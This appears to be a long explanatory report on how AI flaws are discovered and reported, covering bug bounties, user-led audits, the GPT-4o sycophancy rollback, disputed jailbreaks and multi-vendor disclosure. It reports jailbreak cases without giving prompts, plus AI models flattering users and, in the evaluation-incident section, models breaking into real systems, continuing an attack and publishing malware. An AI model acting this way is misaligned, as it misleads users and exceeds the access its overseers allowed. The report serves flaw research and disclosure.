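Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that make one of its main AI products take a harmful action, or up to $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to 30000* gives the example of a prompt injection that unlocks somebody's front door. SecurityWeek reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Both accounts can be true if Google pays for the harm an injection causes and not for the injection itself.

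| Programme | What earns the most | Top payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Exceptional security flaws | $172,000 |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 |
| Google AI products | Harmful actions by a main product | $30,000 |
| OpenAI safety | Flaws in agents | $7,500 |

### Why developers keep the scope narrow

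When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it asked people to report safety problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." For example, developers can't fix a model's tendency to flatter its users by correcting one line of code.

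Google staff explain their reasoning more fully in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). They argue that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so it is hard to say whom it harms. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and fixing them all may be impossible.

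The argument about infinite jailbreaks is a good reason not to pay for each one, but a weaker reason to exclude them all, since a company can set a high threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in biology. The argument about harm works when somebody tricks a chatbot into telling a rude joke. It fails for weapons, where the user is the danger to others, and it doesn't apply to a patient who asks an honest question and is told the wrong dose.

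Reproducing the reported flaws is a more practical problem. Brown and Jaycox describe clear, well-written reports, some with video, of flaws that Google's staff still could not reproduce. The staff could not tell whether the report was wrong, they were doing something wrong, or the failure happened once in a hundred tries.

OpenAI's 50% threshold largely solves this for the staff. If an attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. An attack that works 10% of the time needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance. However, the threshold excludes some serious flaws. A prompt injection that works 10% of the time would succeed against about 1,000 agents if a criminal planted it where 10,000 would read it, but OpenAI's published rules would not pay for a report of it.

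Companies also have to limit how many reports they read. Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. That rate is respectable and similar to the rate for Google's other bounties, but Google excluded jailbreaks. Wider rules would attract more reports, and AI-written submissions are already straining bounties. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how such submissions led GitHub to reorganise its own programme.

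### What the money leaves out

These reasons are mostly sound, but together they direct paid testers towards flaws that are easy to specify and verify. It is easy to check whether an agent emailed a stranger, but harder to establish whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women. For that, a tester would need hundreds of paired conversations, a fair way to score the advice and an argument that the difference matters. Even then, the finding would fall outside the main categories of every programme in the table.

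Harms that develop slowly are even harder to find through bounties. If a companion chatbot makes lonely people more isolated over six months, no single reply proves it, and a tester can't reproduce it in an afternoon. In the simple payoff model of a tester who searches for money, such a report has almost no chance of being in scope, so the search isn't worthwhile however skilled the tester is.

OpenAI may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and the report points to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Consistently wrong advice about one drug might qualify, because OpenAI could block or correct it, but bias across a model's answers on many subjects probably would not.

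Companies could pay people to find bias and other systematic flaws. Twitter once ran a bounty for bias, and the organisers of the OLMo event at DEF CON paid for systematic flaws, although their judges had to coach participants. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google planned instead to give grants to particular researchers to study jailbreaks. A grant pays for the work even if nobody finds a discrete bug, so grants would also suit research on bias and harms that develop slowly.

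A company that offers little or no reward for finding a problem may still pay attention to it. OpenAI may learn about bad medical advice from its own tests, hired experts or complaints. But a pharmacist has no financial reason to spend a weekend looking for dangerous answers, while a security engineer could earn thousands of dollars in the same time.

### Entry, discretion and secrecy

Even for flaws that are in scope, the average pay is modest. Excluding survey payments, the 2024 test paid about $19 per estimated hour of work. The public demonstration paid about $15 an hour, all of it to four entrants. In the round on Anthropic's final version, participants spent about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk attack. If that attack had earned the full $35,000, the average would have been about $20 an hour. These rewards make sense for people who enjoy the work or have good reason to think they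 are much better than the other participants.

Participants also risk the company disagreeing with them about whether a finding qualifies. Anthropic decides what counts as substantial harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI may or may not pay for partial successes in biology. Some discretion is unavoidable, because if the rules were precise enough to remove it, people would be tempted to satisfy only the letter of them, as the 2024 participants did with the grading. Anthropic reduced the uncertainty by giving participants the grading criteria. Letting participants appeal to someone outside the company would reduce it further, but none of these programmes mentions a right to do so.

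Anthropic (2025) said it kept a follow-up round in May 2025 invitation-only to give participants timely feedback. In the public demonstration, however, software had told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, so the staff time needed for feedback is not a decisive reason by itself. A better reason is that it is dangerous to give strangers questions about biological weapons or successful answers to them.

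The companies favour applicants with a record of breaking models. OpenAI asks about experience, and Anthropic sought experienced red teamers or people who had shown they could find jailbreaks for its May 2025 round. This is reasonable for testing a filter, but it makes the programmes less likely to recruit a microbiologist who has never attacked a model yet would know which innocent-looking question mattered.

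Secrecy rules vary, even within one company. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. In its security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Google, whose attitude Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence", takes the same approach to publication across its bounties.

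Anthropic has a good reason to be stricter about biology. A company can fix faulty code before anyone publishes the flaw, but a method that beats one filter may also work on a competitor's model or, with small changes, on the repaired filter. That is also an argument against so much secrecy, because the competitor can't defend itself against a method that the finder isn't allowed to disclose. Secrecy also protects Anthropic from criticism, because a participant who believes it wrongly rejected a serious finding can't show the finding to anyone independent.

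### Publicity and sale

A bounty competes with other uses a finder could make of a flaw. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted an audience or a job, and a public jailbreak can help with both. For them, a non-disclosure agreement is a drawback, because it lets them name the programme they took part in but not describe what they achieved.

Anthropic has partly adapted to this. Since May 2025 it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biology that somebody noticed on social media or another public forum, so it can learn about a jailbreak even if the person who posted it never contacts the company. By then, though, other people who saw the post have had a chance to use it.

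Researchers could also sell a flaw. A way into OpenAI employees' accounts could plausibly be worth far more than $6,500 to a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. Most researchers would refuse to sell for moral or legal reasons, so a company doesn't have to match the highest bid, but it must pay enough that honest people bother to look. In November, OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges on average, which suggests that it thought the old rewards were too low.

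Neither bounty programs nor criminals pay much for examples of ordinary bad advice or bias. Someone who finds that a chatbot recommends worse loans to people with foreign names therefore gives up little money by posting the evidence online, where other users can at least check it.

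## Flaws found by users after release

Users come across bias, bad advice and unwelcome changes in a model's manner whether or not anyone offers a bounty for finding them. Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the ways people detect, investigate and make sense of harmful machine behaviour during ordinary use. In one of the 15 cases they collected, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users then found more countries with the same error. A Persian speaker sending condolences could discover this error by accident, but a hired tester would have had to know Persian and think of combining condolences with a nationality.

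### Twitter's cropped photographs

One of the 15 cases led Twitter to publish its own test, so we can check what the users got right. In 2018 the company began using a model to crop photographs in people's feeds. The model predicted where people would look first and centred the crop there. In September 2020, a user posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face, and Twitter's preview left the colleague out. When the user, who has lighter skin, swapped the two halves of the picture, the preview still left the colleague out.

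Other people ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, a user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

Twitter had tested the model before release. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that staff put faces from two groups side by side, 200 times for each pair of groups, and found no racial or gender bias. After the complaints, Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), in which they drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarises the results.

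| People in the picture | Model's choice |
|---|---|
| A woman and a man | The woman, 58% of the time |
| A white person and a Black person | The white person, 54% |
| A white woman and a Black woman | The white woman, 57% |
| A white man and a Black man | The white man, 52% |

The original test was probably too small to detect the preference reliably. If a model chooses the white face 54% of the time, a test with 200 pairs will detect the preference only about one time in five. But the two tests used different photographs, so the true rates may also have differed.

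The users were right that the model treated races differently, but their examples made the bias look much stronger than it was. Given a white man and a Black man, the model chose the white man only slightly more than half the time, so a user could have found nearly as many pairs in which it chose the Black man. One user tried to avoid this problem by running 92 trials with a standard set of faces on a plain white background, and the model favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model responds to contrast, because most of their celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Some users had also complained that the model preferred men to women, but the larger test found that it preferred women.

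Another complaint was that the model focused on women's bodies. It began in January 2019, when the preview of a news article's picture cut off the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Few people took it up, and Shen and colleagues don't know why it drew so much less attention than the racial case. Twitter eventually checked 100 photographs of each sex. About three crops in each group missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. This is some evidence against a systematic flaw, but the sample was small.

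In May 2021, about eight months after the posts about race, Twitter began showing photographs with standard proportions in full, having concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. The change addressed all the complaints, including those that Twitter's test had not supported.

#### The bias bounty

Twitter then held a contest for outsiders to find more harms. It ran from July 30 to August 6, 2021, and was open to anyone with a HackerOne account (Twitter, 2021). Tech Brew (2021) reports that entrants had access to the model's code and that the prizes totaled $7,000.

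Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner showed that the model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that it rarely chose people with white hair, and the third-placed entrant found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

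This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can judge whether findings were new to a developer, because Twitter had published its own analysis in May. That analysis covered race and gender but not age, weight or script. Unfortunately, the findings could change little because Twitter was already abandoning the crop. But the company planned to use the bounty's grading scheme in its own risk assessments, and it pointed out that other companies might be using models trained on the same public data.

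AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the bounty but objected that Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm that anybody could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. The algorithm that arranges people's timelines would have been a more useful target. The prizes also averaged only $1,400 per winner.

### Which complaints spread

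The attention a complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is right. From 2011, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forum, tested rival explanations, attracted wide publicity and sued, but lost for lack of scientific evidence.

Booking.com users found a flaw that was much easier to prove. If they gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category, the site still showed a score of 2.5 out of 10. But they could communicate only through their hotel reviews, and few people heard about the problem. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1, and Shen and colleagues think the users probably contributed to the change.

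Developers should give users a place to compare what they have seen, and should test users' claims before they become widely known. Shen and colleagues' cases suggest that discussion helps people rule out explanations like the red tie, which they can't do from isolated reports.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users at the expense of honest advice. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

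The model generally did well on automated tests, including tests of its behaviour. Safety testing focused on people who might misuse the model, so it did little to check whether the model flattered users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who got the update seemed to like it.

The only warning came from experienced staff who chat with each new model before release, some of whom reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed their vague impression against favourable test results and released the model.

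Within days, there were widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognised that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

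OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written guidelines for its models discouraged it, but OpenAI learned only that weekend how badly this version behaved. It had been watching user feedback together with other signals from early use, so we can't tell how much the complaints contributed to the decision.

Users had also helped to cause the flaw. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, and for this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If people who show the model a weak business plan click thumbs-up more often for praise than for criticism, training makes praise more likely for the next person with a weak plan. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this change and several others had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

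The public rewarded flattery when rating single replies, since one compliment is pleasant, and then objected to it. A pattern of flattery is more obvious to someone who has received twenty compliments in a day or seen other people's screenshots.

The number of users may also have mattered. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in 100,000 wrote a detailed complaint, a trial with 20,000 people would probably produce none, while the full release would produce about 5,000.

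OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give staff impressions more weight and let such problems block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. Volunteers could well have liked this update too, so the company would need to read their comments as well as count their ratings.

### Complaints that looked like noise

OpenAI reacted within days because the change in ChatGPT was so obvious. When a decline is patchy, users may be right for weeks before a company can confirm it. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company eventually traced a month of complaints to three changes.

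On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much the tool reasoned by default, to make it faster. The company's own tests had already shown a slight loss of quality, so Anthropic learned from users only that they minded the loss. It reversed the change on April 7.

The second change was a bug that Anthropic did not know about. From March 26, if a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the tool kept discarding its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff had all failed to catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10 and later decided that more of its staff should use exactly the version that customers get.

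The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic withdrew it four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in one measure. Users' complaints had started the investigation, but staff found the cause.

Some of the outside evidence was substantial. LeadDev quotes one user, Laurenzo, who cited an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by the tool. LeadDev also reports that Anthropic stayed largely silent through weeks of complaints. Anthropic later said that people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the repairs possible.

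Anthropic said the first reports had been hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It had given the same explanation in 2025, after users noticed worse answers from Claude in early August and the company did not start investigating until late that month. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first of three bugs initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If 1% of ordinary replies drew a complaint and 5% of faulty ones did, a bug of that size would raise the complaint rate only from 1% to about 1.03%.

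Privacy rules also slowed the 2025 investigation, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Since these rules protect users by restricting what engineers can see, a complaint can be far more useful if it includes an example.

### The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Shortly afterwards, Pliny the Liberator, an online figure known for jailbreaks, claimed to have defeated the model's restrictions and posted screenshots as examples. Screenshots alone may not establish what happened.

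According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It acknowledged that people can coax a model into continuing after it has refused, but called this a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. It said its strongest protections are filters that work separately from the model, and that a review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past them to obtain dangerous material.

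Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "jailbreak". Anthropic reserves the term for attacks that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. If a model's own refusals count as a safeguard, persuading the model to answer anyway is also a jailbreak, even when the answer is harmless. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) takes the less forgiving view that the restriction on cyberattacks failed within days.

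Anthropic's explanation is plausible, particularly because Fable 5 was designed to pass sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could explain answers that did not come from Fable 5. But only Anthropic could check the logs, and it had a commercial interest in the result. Neither side documented a flaw that was new to Anthropic or a fix prompted by the post.

A report by researchers at Amazon had much greater consequences. They found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

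Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product. Before release, government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had warned at launch that narrower ones probably existed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that all eight other models the company tried, some of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration.

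Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. It restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1 and opened a HackerOne programme for reports of similar jailbreaks.

The new filter is good evidence that the report changed the product. The suspension is weaker evidence that the flaw was serious, because it rested on the government's judgement, which Anthropic disputed. Amazon's researchers are also not typical users, since their company works with Anthropic on security, and a hobbyist with the same finding might have struggled to get anyone's attention.

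### Break-ins that no user could have reported

Three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic found a far more serious problem in its records. On July 21, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were supposed to be attacking fictional targets and had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a mistake in how Anthropic and an outside partner had set up the tests.

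In the most serious case, a model got into a company's database and continued its attack after recognising that the system was probably real. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

Ordinary users could not have found this because they do not see the company's internal tests or logs. One of the models was an internal research version, and all of them ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public products. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by July 27, and neither had noticed the break-in.

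But access to the logs was not enough either. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had the evidence for about three months before a competitor's disclosure prompted staff to look for it. They had found all three incidents by the second day. This suggests that outsiders can sometimes help a developer find a flaw by publishing what went wrong in their own systems.

Outside testers who run their own experiments can also find this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet in August. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and had its own record of what the model did.

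### Failures without a complaint

The user complaints show that users sometimes notice a flaw before the developer does, or before the developer takes it seriously, but we can't tell from these cases how often that happens. Shen and colleagues searched news and social media for cases, so they were unlikely to find failures that nobody publicised. Companies also rarely publish the flaws that staff fix before release, so we can't compare how many flaws users and staff find.

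Most failures probably produce no complaint. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI. In 79% of the failures they identified, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. At that rate, if a model failed in 1,000 conversations, users would show overt signs of trouble in 210. If one in 20 of those users sent a report, the developer would receive about ten reports.

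Users may notice some of the failures that are classed as invisible. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which reproduces Potts and Sudhof's categories, includes among these failures conversations in which the user stops replying. Some of those users may have known that the answer was useless. Potts and Sudhof also replaced the original answers with ones from three newer models and found far fewer failures, though most of those that remained were still invisible. Since the original users never saw the new answers, this part of the study is weaker evidence about how people react to current models.

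#### Answers beyond the user's knowledge

Potts and Sudhof call one kind of invisible failure the "Confidence Trap", in which a model confidently states something false and the user accepts it and may build on it. For instance, someone who asks how long a cooked dish keeps in the fridge usually doesn't know, so they may not notice a wrong answer.

Even people with some medical training often miss false statements by AI. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting them, and 44.2% accurate in complex cases. If the trainees had to choose between true and false, they did little better than guessing. Patients would presumably do no better, so a lack of complaints about a chatbot's medical advice is very weak evidence that the advice is sound.

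Developers could estimate what users miss by having pharmacists read a random sample of conversations about medicines, including ones where the user seemed satisfied. If the pharmacists found 50 serious errors and users had reported two of them, users would be catching about 4%. Developers would need permission to use the conversations, and the pharmacists would miss some errors too, but voluntary reports alone can't provide this estimate.

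#### Answers that please

Some failures go unreported because users like them. In experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the model that gave them more. Sycophancy can also make other errors harder to notice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

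The same tendency appears in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At a rate of one in 2,000, a million conversations a day would still include 500 severe cases.

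In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers measured the potential for harm, and in most cases could not tell whether anyone was harmed. Some users may also have been right to like the help they got. But in a few conversations, people had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them, then returned to express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". If they had clicked thumbs-up when the message first appeared, Anthropic would have received a favourable rating for an answer they later regretted.

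## Surveys and interviews: whether reports reach developers and get used

Noticing a failure helps the developer only if a report reaches the right staff and they act on it. Many people who look for failures on purpose plan to do something with their findings other than report them to the developer.

### The finders and what they want

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* is based on interviews with 22 people in eight countries who had built or reused collections of attacks on language models. Fifteen were PhD students, all had a background in computer science, and only three worked in industry. The interviewers sought out people whose datasets and papers had attracted the most attention, so the findings apply better to prominent academics than to hobbyists or company staff.

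Twelve of the 22 had created their own datasets, typically lists of prompts that anyone can download and try on a model. Publishing a dataset is a reasonable alternative to reporting a flaw, because it can reach all developers at once and they can reuse it on their next models. But developers don't have to respond to it, and its creator may never learn whether the flaws were fixed.

The interviewees disagreed about which work was worth doing. One wanted scalable ways to fix problems as well as find them. Another, trained in machine learning, disliked rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little to the technology. A reworded prompt that gets past a repaired filter could be very useful to the company that built the filter, but machine-learning researchers tend to value new and efficient methods more.

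Ten interviewees worked with other people's datasets and adopted the definitions of harm that came with them, usually without question. One noticed that a dataset of more than 100 labelled harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Another, building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. If many later datasets borrow from a few early ones, a model can pass all of them despite being tested on only a narrow set of harms.

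Several interviewees recognized gaps in their field. Nineteen of the 22 studied attacks that consist of a single message, although some pointed out that a model may fail only after a longer conversation. One described asking a model in English and in Chinese whether long phone use would affect eyesight. The English answer was a harsh warning that it would ruin the user's eyesight, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another interviewee was unsure whether to class prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked.

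One of the 22 interviewees said that it takes a professional to judge whether an answer about making poison gas is accurate, but none of them had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. So the people best equipped to give developers well-organised evidence mostly lack knowledge of fields such as law and medicine, and that knowledge is a main reason for consulting outsiders.

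*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by the research institute Data & Society, looked more directly at public participation. It found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows the same four steps: an organiser gathers critical thinkers, gives them access to a system, asks them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyses the results to reduce that behaviour and test later models.

Practitioners who had done red-teaming in other fields often objected to calling prompting alone "red-teaming". Military and security red teams also question an organisation's plans and routines, and safety researchers have traced disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly to normal working practices. AI companies have had failures of this kind too, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters on its contractors' platforms.

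The study also presents public events as valuable education, because they teach people to use models while staying alert to their failures. This could help developers indirectly, since someone who has spent an hour getting a chatbot to invent laws is more likely to check the next legal answer and to recognise a false one as worth reporting.

### Legal risk and account bans

Testing a model can put the tester in breach of contract, because AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or work out how a model is built, which is what red-teamers try to do. Longpre and colleagues give a sample report in which an outsider recovers part of an OpenAI model's weights through its public interface. OpenAI would want to know about this, but by sending the report the outsider admits that the method may have broken OpenAI's terms on reverse engineering.

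A lawsuit is the most frightening risk, but losing an account is a more common one. Software for detecting criminal use can't easily distinguish criminals from researchers, since both send forbidden requests. If each test message had a 1% chance of triggering a ban, someone who sent 100 would have about a 63% chance of losing the account. A person who also uses the account for work might reasonably decide not to start testing.

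Safe harbours are meant to remove this risk by protecting people who do research in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Security researchers already have some protection, including limited exemptions from US copyright law. In 2024 Longpre and co-authors proposed a safe harbour for AI, which asked companies to promise not to sue people who follow published rules for good-faith research, or suspend their accounts for it. They also suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers to help companies decide whom to trust, and that people who lost their accounts should have a clear way to appeal.

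Somebody who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher to get the protection offered to testers. Rules such as requiring prompt reports and forbidding testers to touch other people's data can reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because a criminal can send a report after taking what he wanted. A company could sensibly give broad protection to people testing for bias or bad advice, where a false claim does little damage, and require vetting for work on weapons.

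A company's promise also can't override criminal law. A researcher who shows that an image generator produces sexual images of children may commit an offence just by keeping or submitting the evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people of this risk. Child-safety experts advised researchers to send the evidence to the proper authorities and to give the developer, at most, a report without the images or prompts.

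A second proposal, in 2025, combined legal protection with standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected. By late 2026, the leading companies had adopted parts of this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had forms for security flaws that allowed public disclosure, and Anthropic's accepted anonymous reports. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks, unlike its security bounty, still restricted publication. The assessors embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI had contracts that permitted testing. These arrangements do little for someone who probes a chatbot's safeguards from an ordinary account without joining a programme.

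Anonymity offers some protection where no safe harbour exists, but it makes a report harder to improve, because reviewers can't ask for more evidence if the sender left no contact details. At DEF CON in 2024, a judge asked for twelve more prompts, which helped turn a promising report into a prize-winning one.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know what reporting channels existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary users presumably know even less.

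Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some way of coordinating with other organisations. The systems also differed in what they accepted and how much they required from reporters, as these eight examples show.

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
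| Anthropic, security form | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty form | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

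The last three come from computer security. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and companies handle vulnerabilities together. MITRE is a research organisation whose ATLAS project catalogues attacks on AI, and CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The column on scope probably matters most to someone who isn't a security specialist. A person who notices that a chatbot recommends worse loans to people with foreign names has found a flaw, but it may not count as a "vulnerability", and they may be unable to prove an "incident" in which somebody lost money. Even specialists can struggle, since Google defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its bounty, and more than one of OpenAI's forms could cover the same problem.

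Longer forms discourage people from reporting, but short ones can leave developers without the facts they need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and how the reporter accessed the model. For example, people can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products, and it may behave differently in each. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Engineers who are told only that "Claude gave me a dangerous dose" could therefore test the wrong version.

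Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, since a method already circulating online is more urgent. Only CERT and Google asked about this on their forms. Academics warned that asking for the cause of a flaw may be pointless, because outsiders usually can't tell.

### One jailbreak, eight companies

A flaw in one company's model often exists in others, because developers use similar methods and data. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. A company that has just fixed a problem gains little by telling a rival. The person who found the flaw therefore has to contact every company, learn each one's rules and enter much of the same information again.

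The forms from Anthropic, Google and CERT, together with OpenAI's content form, have at least 32 required fields, many with the same answers. Few people will fill them all in without pay. If someone who found a flaw had a 70% chance of completing each of eight companies' forms, independently of the others, the chance that all eight companies would receive a report would be about 6%.

A coordinator can take over the work of reporting a flaw to each affected company. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak called Inception that worked on services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Another jailbreak, from a different finder, worked on seven of the eight. Without a coordinator, the two finders would have needed to send 15 reports.

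CERT notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on April 8. It published its note on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17 days.

DeepSeek replied after three weeks. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a weakness in the design of its system, and said it would keep improving its protections. CERT then listed DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the same note names DeepSeek's service among those Inception had worked on. CERT recorded the status of each of the other six companies as unknown and said it had received no statement from them.

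The note nevertheless says that various vendors had made statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. That may be true, since a company can fix its product without announcing it, but readers cannot tell from the note which companies changed something or whether the changes worked. CERT delivered the reports but had no power to make vendors answer them.

CERT also judged the jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own but more worrying because they affected so many services. Each company could reasonably treat the problem as minor even though CERT, as coordinator, considered it serious. A company that ranks reports only by the harm its own product could do will give such flaws too little priority.

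### A common form

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to let a person describe a flaw once and send the report to many organisations. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next, so a person reporting a legal case that a model made up doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. Reports involving child sexual abuse material stop there, and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

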